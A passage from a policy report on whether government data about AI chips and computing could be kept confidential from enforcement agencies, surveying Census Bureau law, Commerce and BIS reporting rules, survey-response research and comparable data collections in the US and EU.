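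Data from a survey of AI chips could be reused in the same way. An agency could compare firms' returns with export licences and publish the number of operators that appear to hold unlicensed chips. The published count would name no one, but it would alert investigators to possible violations.

### Control of the staff and the methods

Section 9 lets sworn staff see returns, so a respondent's protection also depends on who those staff are and who gives them orders. A Census Bureau employee told NPR that career civil servants had not done the voting analysis, and that the team included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Oversight Democrats wrote that the Bureau had brought in at least six people with ties to the institute for a wider project on census quality. These claims come from an anonymous employee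 and the president's opponents, but the Bureau, the institute and the White House did not answer NPR's questions.

The Commerce Department has also changed how the Bureau protects its tables. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June and bans noise infusion, the practice of adding small random changes to figures before publication. Suppose a county's two brickworks employ 70 people between them. If the Bureau published that total, each owner could subtract his own workers to find his rival's. With noise, the Bureau might publish 73, and neither owner could be sure of the answer. The order leaves the Bureau two other methods. It can publish a vaguer figure, such as "50 to 99", or, as a last resort, withhold the figure.

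The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the ban by arguing that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Many users had complained about the noise in the 2020 census. Critics object to how the department acted as well as to the policy. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the order took effect without public comment and overrode the agencies' technical experts. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, argue that the order moves the Bureau back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

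The order does not weaken the legal duty of confidentiality, and its text says that any statute overrides it. If the Bureau obeys both the order and the law, it will publish less detail, but respondents will be no worse off. Respondents would be at risk if officials pressed the Bureau to keep publishing the same detail without noise, as Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users pointed out in Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. So far the Bureau has delayed publication instead. It released the first 2025 results of its main annual household survey six weeks late, and by late November it had set no date for the next batch, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*. The survey's head left on 13 November. Some people told the outlet that she had clashed with political appointees over the noise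 ban, while others blamed more general tension.

Most business indicators already rely on withholding figures, so the ban on noise affects them less. The Quarterly Financial Report, which the FTC once ran, will go back to withholding figures. The Bureau is still looking for a way to replace noise in County Business Patterns, its annual count of workplaces and workers by industry.

On 19 August, the day after the voting report appeared, the department revised its scientific integrity policy. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* found that the revision removed a ban on officials suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. That ban was in the January 2025 version, issued just before Trump took office. Robert Santos, a former census director, thought the department might have changed the policy to fit what it had just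 done. Neither the department nor the Bureau explained the change to NPR.

The Commerce Department's new policy, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), still prohibits fabrication and falsification. Bureaus with their own procedures investigate complaints themselves. Elsewhere, an officer who reports to the deputy secretary decides whether to investigate, picks the five-member committee and makes the final decision. Complaints about the secretary's or deputy secretary's own staff go to the inspector general, which is a real safeguard. The policy does not change other laws, so the Trust Regulation still requires statistical agencies to be free from undue influence.

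Neither order changes the criminal penalties for disclosure, but both affect the earlier point at which a staff member has to decide whether to resist a superior's request. In 1942, the law still protected census answers when Capt told Dedrick not to let old Bureau habits hamper him.

People may not follow these distinctions. In the autumn of 2026, University of California, Berkeley, pollsters told California voters that the law requires the government to keep their census answers private. Half were confident that the government would do so and 43% were not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A quarter of California voters unsure they will respond* (2026).

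### Security monitoring

In December 2015 Congress passed a cybersecurity law that requires federal agencies to let the Department of Homeland Security scan their internet traffic for attacks. When the scanning software finds signs of malicious code, it sets the data aside for the department's analysts. Those data could include part of a survey return that a firm was sending in at the time.

Statistical agencies used to promise that only their own staff and sworn agents would see a respondent's answers. They began rewriting their pledges at the end of 2016 because they could no longer guarantee this. The Census Bureau added a sentence telling respondents that, under the 2015 law, screening of the systems that transmit their data protects it from cybersecurity risks.

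This weakened the promise only slightly. The law lets analysts use the information only to protect federal systems, and a stolen database would harm respondents far more than an analyst seeing a few lines. The new sentence is also oddly reassuring, because the agencies had to disclose an exception and described it as a protection. Still, they told respondents about the change before collecting more data from them, whereas the Interior Department opened the oil companies' returns in 1957 without warning the companies.

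The episode matters because a law that Congress passed without statistics in mind made part of the pledge untrue, and the agencies had to reword it.

### Tax and voter records

Tax returns are administrative data, and their confidentiality has always had exceptions. Congress wrote the present rules in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to use tax records against its opponents. One exception lets the IRS give another agency a taxpayer's name and address for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The agency must identify the taxpayer, provide an address, and explain why the information is relevant.

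In April 2025 the IRS and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use this exception for immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the department's deportation agency, asked the IRS about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000. For years the IRS had encouraged immigrants without legal status to file tax returns, and many had filed on the understanding that it would not share their information with immigration officers.

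In May 2025 a federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement because, on paper, it only repeated the conditions in the statute. In November another judge in the same court suspended the policy after looking at what the IRS had done. She found that ICE had not met the statute's conditions, partly because it had not supplied proper addresses for the people it asked about. In February 2026 the appeals court in Washington upheld the earlier refusal. Until a judge examined the requests, ICE had been able to use an exception written for individual investigations to ask about more than a million people at once.

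The effect on tax filing is uncertain. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, projected in 2025 that the government could lose about $313 billion in revenue over ten years as immigrants stopped filing or moved into cash work. That figure is based on assumptions about how people would react, not a count of missing returns. A fall in filings by immigrants would be hard to interpret, because deportations, departures and lost jobs would also reduce the number of returns.

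Distrust of the IRS could also affect the census. On 9 September 2026 the Commerce Department proposed using tax records in the 2030 census as evidence of where people live, according to Talking Points Memo's *38 Million Low-Income People Could Be Excluded From Census*. If the rule takes effect, people who stop filing taxes because they fear ICE could be left out of the count.

A similar dispute over voter records has produced firmer rulings. The Justice Department collected states' voter rolls and passed them to an investigative arm of ICE. In October 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan declared the project illegal (Jefferson Public Radio, *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms*, 2026). The night before the November election, another judge held that the government had no statutory authority to send lists of supposed noncitizens to election officials, and that doing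 so violated the Privacy Act, the general federal law on personal records. The Justice Department has appealed the October ruling (Joffe-Block, *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue*, 2026).

None of these cases involved Title 13 or CIPSEA. They show that an agency can do a lot when the law contains an exception, and that courts can stop it, though usually after it has shared the data. Title 13 has no law-enforcement exception that an agreement like the one on tax addresses could rely on.

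### Which routes need the least legal change

The table ranks the routes from the least legal change to the most.

| Route | What has to change | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a table about a small group | Nothing | Totals by area |
| Calling a new use "statistical" | Nothing except the agency's reading of the law | Totals, and pressure to release names |
| Replacing staff or methods | An appointment or a department order | Influence over the people who hold the returns |
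| Stretching an existing exception | An agreement between agencies | Identifiable records, where the law has an exception |
| Reversing a legal opinion | A new Justice Department opinion | Possibly identifiable returns |
| Security monitoring | An act of Congress, which need not mention statistics | Fragments of returns, for cyber defence only |
| Opening the records | An act of Congress that clearly overrides the protection | Identifiable returns, including old ones |

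Officials can take most of these routes without a vote in Congress. Ordering a table or calling a new use statistical can show investigators where to look, though neither gives them a named return. An act that opens the records harms respondents most but is the hardest to pass quietly.

If the Census Bureau surveyed AI chips, control over its staff would deserve the most attention as a way around the promise. The Secretary of Commerce, who signs the orders that bind the Bureau, also oversees BIS. He could not lawfully tell census staff to give BIS a survey response for an enforcement case, but he could decide who works at the Bureau, which projects they take on and which sworn employees of his department have a reason to see the files.

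## Do people and firms answer more truthfully when promised protection?

Researchers can't easily test whether confidentiality makes answers more accurate, because they need to know the true answers to identify false ones. Most studies instead look at how many people return a form or agree to an interview, which is easier to measure. Missing forms do damage statistics, but a survey office knows which ones are missing and can follow up, whereas it usually can't tell which of the returned forms are wrong.

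Mayer (2002), in *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau*, reviewed several decades of research for the Bureau and found little quantitative work on how privacy fears affect the quality of answers. The evidence came mostly from focus groups, which can't measure how common a behavior is. Some participants said they left very personal questions blank or answered them dishonestly, and others thought false answers were a good way to sabotage the census.

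### Changing the wording of the promise

Researchers can test the effect of a confidentiality promise by sending randomly chosen groups the same questionnaire with differently worded statements about confidentiality. If one group returns more forms, the wording is the likely cause. Singer, Von Thurn and Miller (1995) pooled such experiments in *Confidentiality assurances and response* and found no general gain from a stronger assurance. But when the questions were sensitive, assurances improved response by a small but statistically significant amount.

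In a study that the National Research Council published in 1979, interviewers promised one group of people that their answers would stay confidential forever, a second group 75 years of confidentiality, and a third group 25 years. They told a fourth group nothing about confidentiality and a fifth that the answers would be made public. Refusals rose with each weaker promise, but the total increase was very small.

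Dillman, Singer and Clark found a similar result when they sent the short questions from the 1990 census to 30,000 households with two different confidentiality statements. The choice of statement did not significantly affect how many households returned the form. A notice that the law required an answer did raise returns, even when it appeared only on the envelope.

These results are weaker evidence against the promise than they look. Dillman and colleagues tested two statements that both promised confidentiality, so they did not compare a promise with no promise. The short form also collects little that most households would want to hide. In experiments that Mayer describes, a more elaborate assurance even made people less willing to take part, apparently because it led them to expect unpleasant questions.

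Many people also don't believe the assurance, so wording it better will not do much for them. In a 1995 survey, only 9% of respondents said that neither the public nor other government agencies could access identified census records.

Some survey methods protect people without requiring them to trust anyone. In one kind of randomised response survey, each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth, and answers honestly if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the researcher knows that about half the people had to say it and can estimate the true rate from the total. Such methods produce higher estimates of sensitive behaviour, according to a review that Mayer cites. Few people have a reason to confess to something they didn't do, so the higher figures are probably nearer the truth. This is some of the best evidence that protection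 affects honesty and not just cooperation. But respondents can check this kind of protection for themselves, whereas a firm can't check what happens to its return inside an agency.

### Fear of a particular harm

Other researchers have compared people who worry about privacy with people who don't, rather than changing the promise. In *The Impact of Privacy and Confidentiality Concerns on Survey Participation*, Singer, Mathiowetz and Couper (1993) found that people with more concerns were less likely to mail back their 1990 census forms, even after the researchers allowed for demographic differences. The effect differed between black and white respondents. But the concerns explained only about 3% of the variation in returns. In another study of the same census, privacy concerns, alienation and distrust of government together explained about 9%.

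This evidence is also only a correlation. Someone who dislikes the government may both doubt its promises and ignore its letters, and a better firewall would not make that person fill in the form. A comparison of two censuses found the correlation in 1990 but not in 1980.

A 2008 mail experiment came closer to testing the fear that a firewall is supposed to remove. Couper, Singer and colleagues mailed 8,000 people across the United States a questionnaire on sex, money, work or leisure (*Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*). Some letters put the chance that someone would connect the person's name with the answers at one in ten, and others at one in a million. Some also listed possible harms. One letter about the sex survey warned that a partner might find out about an affair or that a health insurer might raise its price.

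The stated odds made no significant difference, although one risk was 100,000 times the other. Listing the harms in the letter significantly reduced the share of people who returned the questionnaire, from about 31% when the letter gave only the odds to about 26%, averaged over both levels of risk. The topic mattered far more than either, since 41% answered the questions on leisure and only 18% answered those on money.

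The researchers also ran an online version, in which people read descriptions of imaginary surveys and rated how likely they would be to take part. The harm mentioned for the survey on personal finances was that the IRS would discover tax cheating and impose a fine, which is what Title 13 is meant to prevent. Mentioning a harm and a one-in-ten risk of it lowered ratings by roughly half a point on a 0-to-10 scale, and by somewhat more for sensitive topics.

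People seem to react to a consequence they can picture and ignore a probability. This helps the case for a firewall, because a ban on enforcement removes a specific consequence. However, the experiment measured how much a warning puts people off, which may differ from how much a promise reassures them. More than two-thirds of the people who received the letters never replied, and among those who did, the warnings made no difference to how many questions they skipped.

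### The citizenship question

In March 2018 the Commerce Secretary announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a citizen. Title 13 would have protected the answers as fully as any others. Research on the citizenship question therefore shows how people with much to fear from enforcement behave when the law already promises them protection.

*Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census* (Brown, Heggeness and colleagues, 2019) studied households that received both the 2010 census, which did not ask about citizenship, and that year's American Community Survey, a much longer questionnaire that did. Fewer households answer the longer form anyway, so the study compared the drop in response between two groups. The drop was 8.0 percentage points larger for households that might include a noncitizen than for households of citizens only. Since about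 28% of households were in the first group, the study predicted that adding the question would lower the national response rate by 2.2 points.

That estimate attributes the whole difference to the citizenship question, although other parts of a long survey may also put immigrants off. The same researchers found more direct evidence of false answers by comparing survey responses with government records. People listed as noncitizens in the records had often skipped the question or answered that they were citizens. Some may have naturalised before the records were updated, but the pattern suggests that legal confidentiality did not persuade everyone to tell the truth.

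In the summer of 2019 the Bureau ran an experiment in which it sent census forms to 480,000 homes and included the citizenship question in half of them. Its first analysis found that the question lowered response by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any type of neighbourhood. Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, suspected that neighbourhoods were too coarse a measure, because even an area with many immigrants has many citizens. So they linked each address to government records showing who probably lived there.

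The drop in response was concentrated in a small group, households containing a noncitizen who was not eligible for a Social Security number. According to KUNR (2025), a public radio station in Nevada, the question widened the response gap between those households and households of US-born white people by more than 2 points. Some households that replied left people off the form, and others abandoned the online version partway through. People identified as Hispanic made up 12.0% of those counted without the question and 11.4% with it, a difference that could reflect both omitted relatives and missing households.

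Surveys that only asked people what they would do had predicted much bigger effects. In one 2019 survey, undocumented immigrants were 55 percentage points less likely to say they would take part if the census asked about citizenship. What people say they will do is a poor guide to what they do, so the experiment deserves more weight. It may still understate the effect. Two weeks after the fieldwork began, the Supreme Court ruled against the way the government had added the question, and the government dropped it a few days later. The records also missed noncitizens who had neither a Social Security number nor a taxpayer number, who may have been the most frightened.

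The experiment changed the question but not the legal promise, so it can't show how many more people would have stayed silent without Title 13. It does show that people can still fear answering a dangerous question when the law protects their answers.

### Who believes the promise

Surveys of trust in the Census Bureau give very different results. Mayer reports that 79% of people in 1990 and 50% in 2000 agreed that the Bureau's promise of confidentiality could be trusted, but the two surveys used different methods. In a 2018 Bureau survey about the coming census, 28% of people said they were very or extremely concerned that it would not keep their answers confidential, according to NPR's *How DOGE's push to amass data could hurt the reliability of future U.S. statistics*. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 34% of people born abroad were very or extremely concerned that their answers would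 be used against them, compared with 22% of everyone else.

Many of the interviewers who promise confidentiality have doubts about it themselves. In Mayer's 1999 survey of the Bureau's interviewers, 22% thought another government agency could get access to the Bureau's data and 26% weren't sure. Some of this doubt may have come from ignorance of the law, which training could fix. But interviewers who don't believe the promise will find it hard to convince respondents.

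In 2025 interviewers told NPR that their job had become harder. Some households brought up DOGE, a team the Trump administration had set up, which sought access to databases across the government. A former field representative said more people were asking how they could know their information would not be sold or given away. A current one said a person had mentioned DOGE when refusing a follow-up interview. Nobody in the lawsuits about DOGE had accused the Bureau of handing over data. Nancy Bates, who used to study survey participation at the Bureau, thought the public doesn't distinguish much between agencies, so a dispute over Social Security or tax records could make people distrust the census as well.

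Accounts from two anonymous interviewers can't show how common such refusals were. The White House correctly replied that some people have always refused to talk to census staff. Comparing response rates for immigrant and other households before and after 2025 would be a better test, though the Bureau would have to account for immigrants who had left the country.

Averages from quiet years may also be a poor guide to how many people will refuse when a campaign persuades them to do so together. Mayer found that privacy concerns had only a small effect on American censuses, yet people in Britain burned their forms in 1971, and the West German protests of 1983 brought more than a thousand lawsuits.

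### Companies

The census and mail experiments all tested households, and companies may behave quite differently. Their lawyers can read section 9 and learn from past cases what happens when a regulator obtains a return.

The best-known evidence about companies is a letter that census director Richard Scammon sent to the Justice Department in June 1961, during the *St. Regis* case. Anderson and Seltzer quote him as saying that the court cases had caused widespread suspicion, that reports were missing from "some of our largest companies" in a few basic series, and that firms were growing more reluctant to supply data voluntarily.

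The timing fits the theory, since an appeals court had ruled against St. Regis six months earlier. But Scammon was arguing for a change of policy, and he gave no names, numbers or comparison with earlier years. Large companies also miss survey deadlines for unrelated reasons. His letter makes it likely that some firms held back, but it doesn't show how many did so because of the court cases.

A year later Scammon told Congress that without confidentiality he would get "just as dubious a set of reports as the imagination of man can devise". He was predicting false answers, whereas his letter had reported only a lack of answers. If Edwin Goldfield remembered the conversation correctly, the FTC staff wanted census returns because they expected them to be honest, so they apparently agreed with Scammon. Neither Scammon nor Goldfield checked a company's return against its books.

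Protection can also improve data by letting companies send in early figures without consulting their lawyers. If a regulator could read the return, a careful company would wait for its auditors and lawyers to review it. Its answers might be true, but they would arrive late, and the lawyers would have chosen the most favourable definition of every term.

Companies may worry more about competitors than about the government. A cloud operator might not want rivals to learn how many chips it owns, even if every one of them is legal. For that operator, a ban on publishing identifiable figures is enough, and a ban on using them for enforcement adds little. Businesses seem to have accepted wartime disclosures to the planning agencies, which is consistent with this view. The *St. Regis* dispute doesn't show which fear matters more, because a return used as evidence in an antitrust trial may also reach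 competitors. A survey office could test this by promising some firms protection only from publication and others protection from regulators as well, then comparing what they report.

If a survey is voluntary, a firm that distrusts the statistics office can decline to reply, and the office knows that the data is missing. If the law requires an answer, the firm can be fined for not replying, so it may send in a wrong number instead. The notices on census envelopes show that legal compulsion brings in more returns, but not that it makes them more accurate. A mandatory survey could have an excellent response rate and still produce worse figures than a voluntary one, and nobody would notice until someone compared the returns with invoices or power bills.

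The number of respondents also matters. A 2-point fall in response among more than 100 million households is a small problem that the Bureau can partly correct by sending interviewers. But if a few companies own most of the chips, Ankeny's warning about the oil returns applies, and one refusal could ruin the total. An office that surveys such an industry can take little reassurance from the small effects in household studies.

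### Pilots' safety reports

American aviation has a system in which people report their own mistakes and the regulator promises not to use the reports against them. In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year because the FAA expected pilots to trust NASA more.

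Under section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA may not use a report sent to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities. NASA removes details that identify the pilot from all other reports before adding them to its database.

Pilots also get a reward for reporting. When the FAA discovers a violation from another source, such as radar, it normally waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

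In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year, up from a few thousand a year in the early 1980s. The ban on enforcement use dates from 1979 and has barely changed, so it can't explain most of that growth. Part of the growth comes from airlines' own reporting schemes, which forward reports to NASA.

Critics complain that the waiver lets careless pilots avoid a penalty by filling in a form, and that some file mainly for that reason. The reports also can't be used to measure how often something goes wrong, because pilots choose what to report and NASA doesn't verify most of it. A rise in reports about one airport may only mean that pilots there have started filing more. Safety investigators can still learn a lot from a single honest account of a near miss, but counting the chips in a country requires answers from nearly everyone.

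The pilot reporting scheme is good evidence that people will describe their own violations to one government agency when the law keeps the account from another. It is weaker evidence that a promise of protection alone would have the same effect, because a pilot who reports may keep their licence, while a company that answers a census gets nothing in return.

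## What computing data do governments already collect, and can it be used for enforcement?

Several agencies in the United States and Europe already collect data related to compute. Some ask about chips, some about electricity, and a few about what companies do with AI. The most ambitious American plan, from BIS, which also enforces export controls, never took effect.

### The reports BIS wanted from AI developers

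In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful AI models and largest computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

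A company would have had to report if it trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or planned to within six months. It would also have had to report acquiring a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second and links between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counting 16-bit operations. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

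Each quarter, the company would have emailed BIS to say what it had done and what it planned. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover its training plans, its security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A company with nothing new to report would have had to say so for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

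BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With so few respondents, it could have published little without exposing individual firms. BIS wanted the data to assess whether the defence industry could rely on these models and whether the government should intervene, not to publish tables. Much of that use would be nonstatistical under CIPSEA's definitions. The law firm Freshfields expected the reports to inform later regulation, including export controls.

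### What the Defense Production Act promises

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. The act's confidentiality clause, 50 U.S.C. § 4555(d), protects information that the president considers confidential or that the supplier asks to keep confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose this information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces up to a year in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both. BIS said it would treat everything companies submitted as confidential under this clause.

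The clause limits disclosure but not use. Suppose a developer reported a cluster of 120,000 chips, and a BIS agent knew of licences and purchases for only 90,000. The agent could use the report to open an investigation without disclosing it outside BIS, which the clause would allow but Title 13 would forbid.

It is less clear whether BIS could give the report to the Justice Department. "Disclosed" could include passing information to another agency. From 1953 until 1992, the section had a paragraph about the files of the Office of Price Stabilization, which had controlled prices during the Korean War. That paragraph barred disclosure "to another Federal agency", but let the Justice Department have the files for whatever use it thought necessary. One possible reading is that Congress named other agencies when it meant to keep them out, so the ordinary clause keeps out only the public. Another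 is that the Justice Department needed an exception because the ban would otherwise have covered it.

In either case the president can lift the protection by making a determination, without asking Congress or a court and without telling the company. A newer part of the same chapter addresses enforcement more directly. The U.S. Code's *Exemption from disclosure* requires officials to keep filings from the public but lets them disclose filings that are relevant to "any administrative or judicial action or proceeding".

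The act limits when officials can ask for information. The president's regulations must ensure that an inquiry has a defined scope and that no federal agency already has adequate data available. If the Census Bureau counted chips, a company could cite the second condition when BIS asked it for the same figures. BIS would reply, with some justification, that Census returns it can't use are not available to it.

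President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized its proposal for quarterly reports. The revocation did not require BIS to destroy the answers to the January 2024 survey, so the bureau may still have them. The government's power to demand information under the Defense Production Act does not depend on the order. That power has an expiry date, but Congress has extended it many times, and the act lets the president keep using the power for two years after it lapses.

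### Cloud customers and chips abroad

In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The data was meant for enforcement, and the department could have restricted or banned accounts linked to particular countries or people. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

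The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted the same customers' remote access to chips with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will give companies from China or other listed countries access to a significant amount of compute. BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

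The BIS interim final rule requires new reports on compute. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the user or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters using that exception must file monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Another exception covers compute used only for systems that recommend products or content. Suppliers relying on it must tell BIS who the customer is, how much total processing performance (TPP) the customer gets and what checks the supplier made, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

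The rule also requires exporters to keep records that BIS can ask for later. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and be able to produce it. If the data centre won't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

The monthly reports will give BIS data on some of the chips going to American companies in five countries, and BIS could publish totals. But the reports are administrative data, and a company that reports a shipment is also showing that it qualifies for an exception. The rule may not survive intact, since WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade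 minister has also said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, but it is the only source for this.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, officials must generally keep reports like these from the public, but can release them if the Secretary of Commerce decides that this is in the national interest. BIS can also use them in its own cases. In BIS's reports to Congress on licences, the U.S. Code exempts end-users' names from public disclosure but not aggregate statistics.

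The 2018 act also requires any federal agency that obtains information relevant to enforcing export controls to share it with the agencies that enforce them. It makes an exception for information protected by section 9 of Title 13 and has a separate rule for tax returns, but it does not mention CIPSEA. Inconsistent laws passed after December 2002 override CIPSEA, so BIS could argue that it is entitled to an EIA return listing a company's chips. The EIA could respond that Congress re-enacted CIPSEA in January 2019, five months after the export act, and kept the ban on nonstatistical use. But Congress also kept the 2002 date, which supports BIS's argument. A court might well side with the EIA, but a company deciding whether to answer a survey would have reason to prefer the protection of Title 13.

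### Export filings

Title 13 does not protect everything collected under it. An exporter must file an electronic declaration for any shipment that needs an export licence, and for most shipments containing more than $2,500 worth of one type of goods. The declaration lists the exporter, the foreign recipient, the type of goods, their quantity, value and destination, and any export licence. The Census Bureau collects these declarations under chapter 9 of Title 13 and uses them to produce the country's monthly export figures.

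Customs officers and BIS agents use the same declarations to enforce export controls. They can do so because section 9 of Title 13 is not among the general provisions that chapter 9 of the title applies to export statistics. The declarations are still exempt from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest. Congress also gave BIS agents the power to investigate violations of chapter 9 and made knowingly filing a false declaration a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

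The Census Bureau collects both business surveys and export reports under the same title of federal law, but BIS can use only the export reports against the companies that file them. If a chip company reports a shipment to Singapore, for example, BIS can use that report, even though it cannot use the company's survey answer about its annual sales of the same chips.

Export declarations still produce usable statistics because exporters have strong reasons to file them. Goods are not allowed to leave the port without a declaration, and officers can open a crate and compare its contents with the form. A survey of chips already installed in data centres would have neither advantage.

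Smugglers still lie on export declarations. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that they had exported or tried to export. Prosecutors said the conspirators had falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and their destinations. When a false declaration goes undetected, it also enters the trade statistics, so published figures on chip exports are least reliable for the shipments that matter most to enforcers. This is hard to blame on enforcement use alone, because smugglers have to deceive customs officers whether or not the forms are also used for statistics.

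### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

A government that knows a data centre's electricity use can roughly estimate its computing capacity. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts could run about 70,000 of them.

The EIA tried to collect such data from cryptocurrency miners, who run warehouses of specialised computers to earn bitcoin. In January 2024 it told OMB that a rising bitcoin price was encouraging miners to use more power while cold weather was straining the grid. OMB approved an emergency survey, which let the EIA skip the public notice and comment periods the Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires. Commercial miners had to report their electricity use every month for six months or face fines.

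Riot Platforms, a large mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in federal court in Waco on 22 February, arguing that there was no emergency. The next day the judge temporarily blocked the survey, and on 1 March the EIA settled. It agreed to end the survey, destroy the answers it had already received, and allow 60 days of public comment on any new version.

The case concerned procedure, so the judge did not have to decide how well the law protected the miners' answers, but he counted the disclosure of proprietary information among the harms they faced. If the EIA collected the answers without a CIPSEA pledge, the energy law behind the 1991 ruling applied to them. The EIA's standard notice on forms without that pledge warns that other officials may use the answers for regulation and law enforcement.

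A lawsuit by one company and one trade association ended the compulsory survey of the industry in about a week. The lawsuit, rather than the EIA's promise, also led to the destruction of the data miners had already submitted. AI developers and cloud operators have at least as much money for lawyers, which is a reason to follow the ordinary approval process even when the figures seem urgent.

### Data centres' energy use

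The EIA's main survey of commercial buildings asks whether a building contains a data centre and how much energy the building uses. Owners and managers answer voluntarily, under a CIPSEA pledge that the EIA will use their answers only for statistics. The survey is poorly suited to counting compute because it samples all kinds of buildings and takes years to complete. When the EIA tested a special questionnaire for data centres as part of the 2018 survey, it had trouble finding data centres and persuading respondents to cooperate. In 2026 it turned to pilot surveys of data centres in a few regions.

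The EIA does not offer the pledge on every form. A data centre that runs its own grid-connected power plant of at least one megawatt has to describe the plant on a separate compulsory form, most of which the EIA publishes. So the EIA may keep a company's electricity use confidential but publish information about its generators.

The European Union went further with its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year. A 2024 regulation lists what goes into a European database, including each site's energy and water use, installed power, reused waste heat, and the amount of data it stores and processes. The first reports were due in September 2024. Operators do not have to report how many AI chips they have.

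The regulation requires the European Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual data centres confidential because they affect the operators' commercial interests. The public sees only totals for each country and for the whole Union. This protects a company against its rivals and journalists, but it is not a firewall, because the confidentiality clause does not limit governments to statistical uses of the figures.

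The omission matters in Germany, where a 2023 law limits how much extra energy a data centre may use for cooling and other overheads. The reports that operators send to the government, which it feeds into the European database, contain the figures that would reveal a breach. The EU's statistics regulation does not protect operators, because it covers data that statistical offices collect for European statistics, and the energy database comes from a different kind of law.

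The AI Act, a separate EU law, requires developers to notify the Commission if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the amount in the BIS proposal. The Commission has to respect trade secrets, but it collects the notices to decide which developers must follow stricter rules.

### Questions about the use of AI

Of the computing data that governments collect, answers to the least sensitive questions have the clearest legal protection. Since September 2023, the Census Bureau's voluntary Business Trends and Outlook Survey has asked a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they use AI. The compulsory Annual Business Survey has also asked about AI and other technologies. Section 9 of Title 13 protects the answers to both surveys.

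The questions cover whether a company uses AI and what for, not how many chips it owns. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as a hospital group that uses AI to read scans. The Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which is also compulsory, collects figures on capital spending but does not separate AI chips from other equipment.

### Sorting the collections

In the table, "both" means that officials use the data for statistics or studies and no rule bars enforcers from getting them. "Enforcement" means that a regulator collects the data to apply its own rules. Only data from the Census Bureau's surveys and the EIA's pledged surveys are off limits to enforcers, and neither group of surveys counts chips.

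| Data | Who reports | Law | Position in late 2026 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
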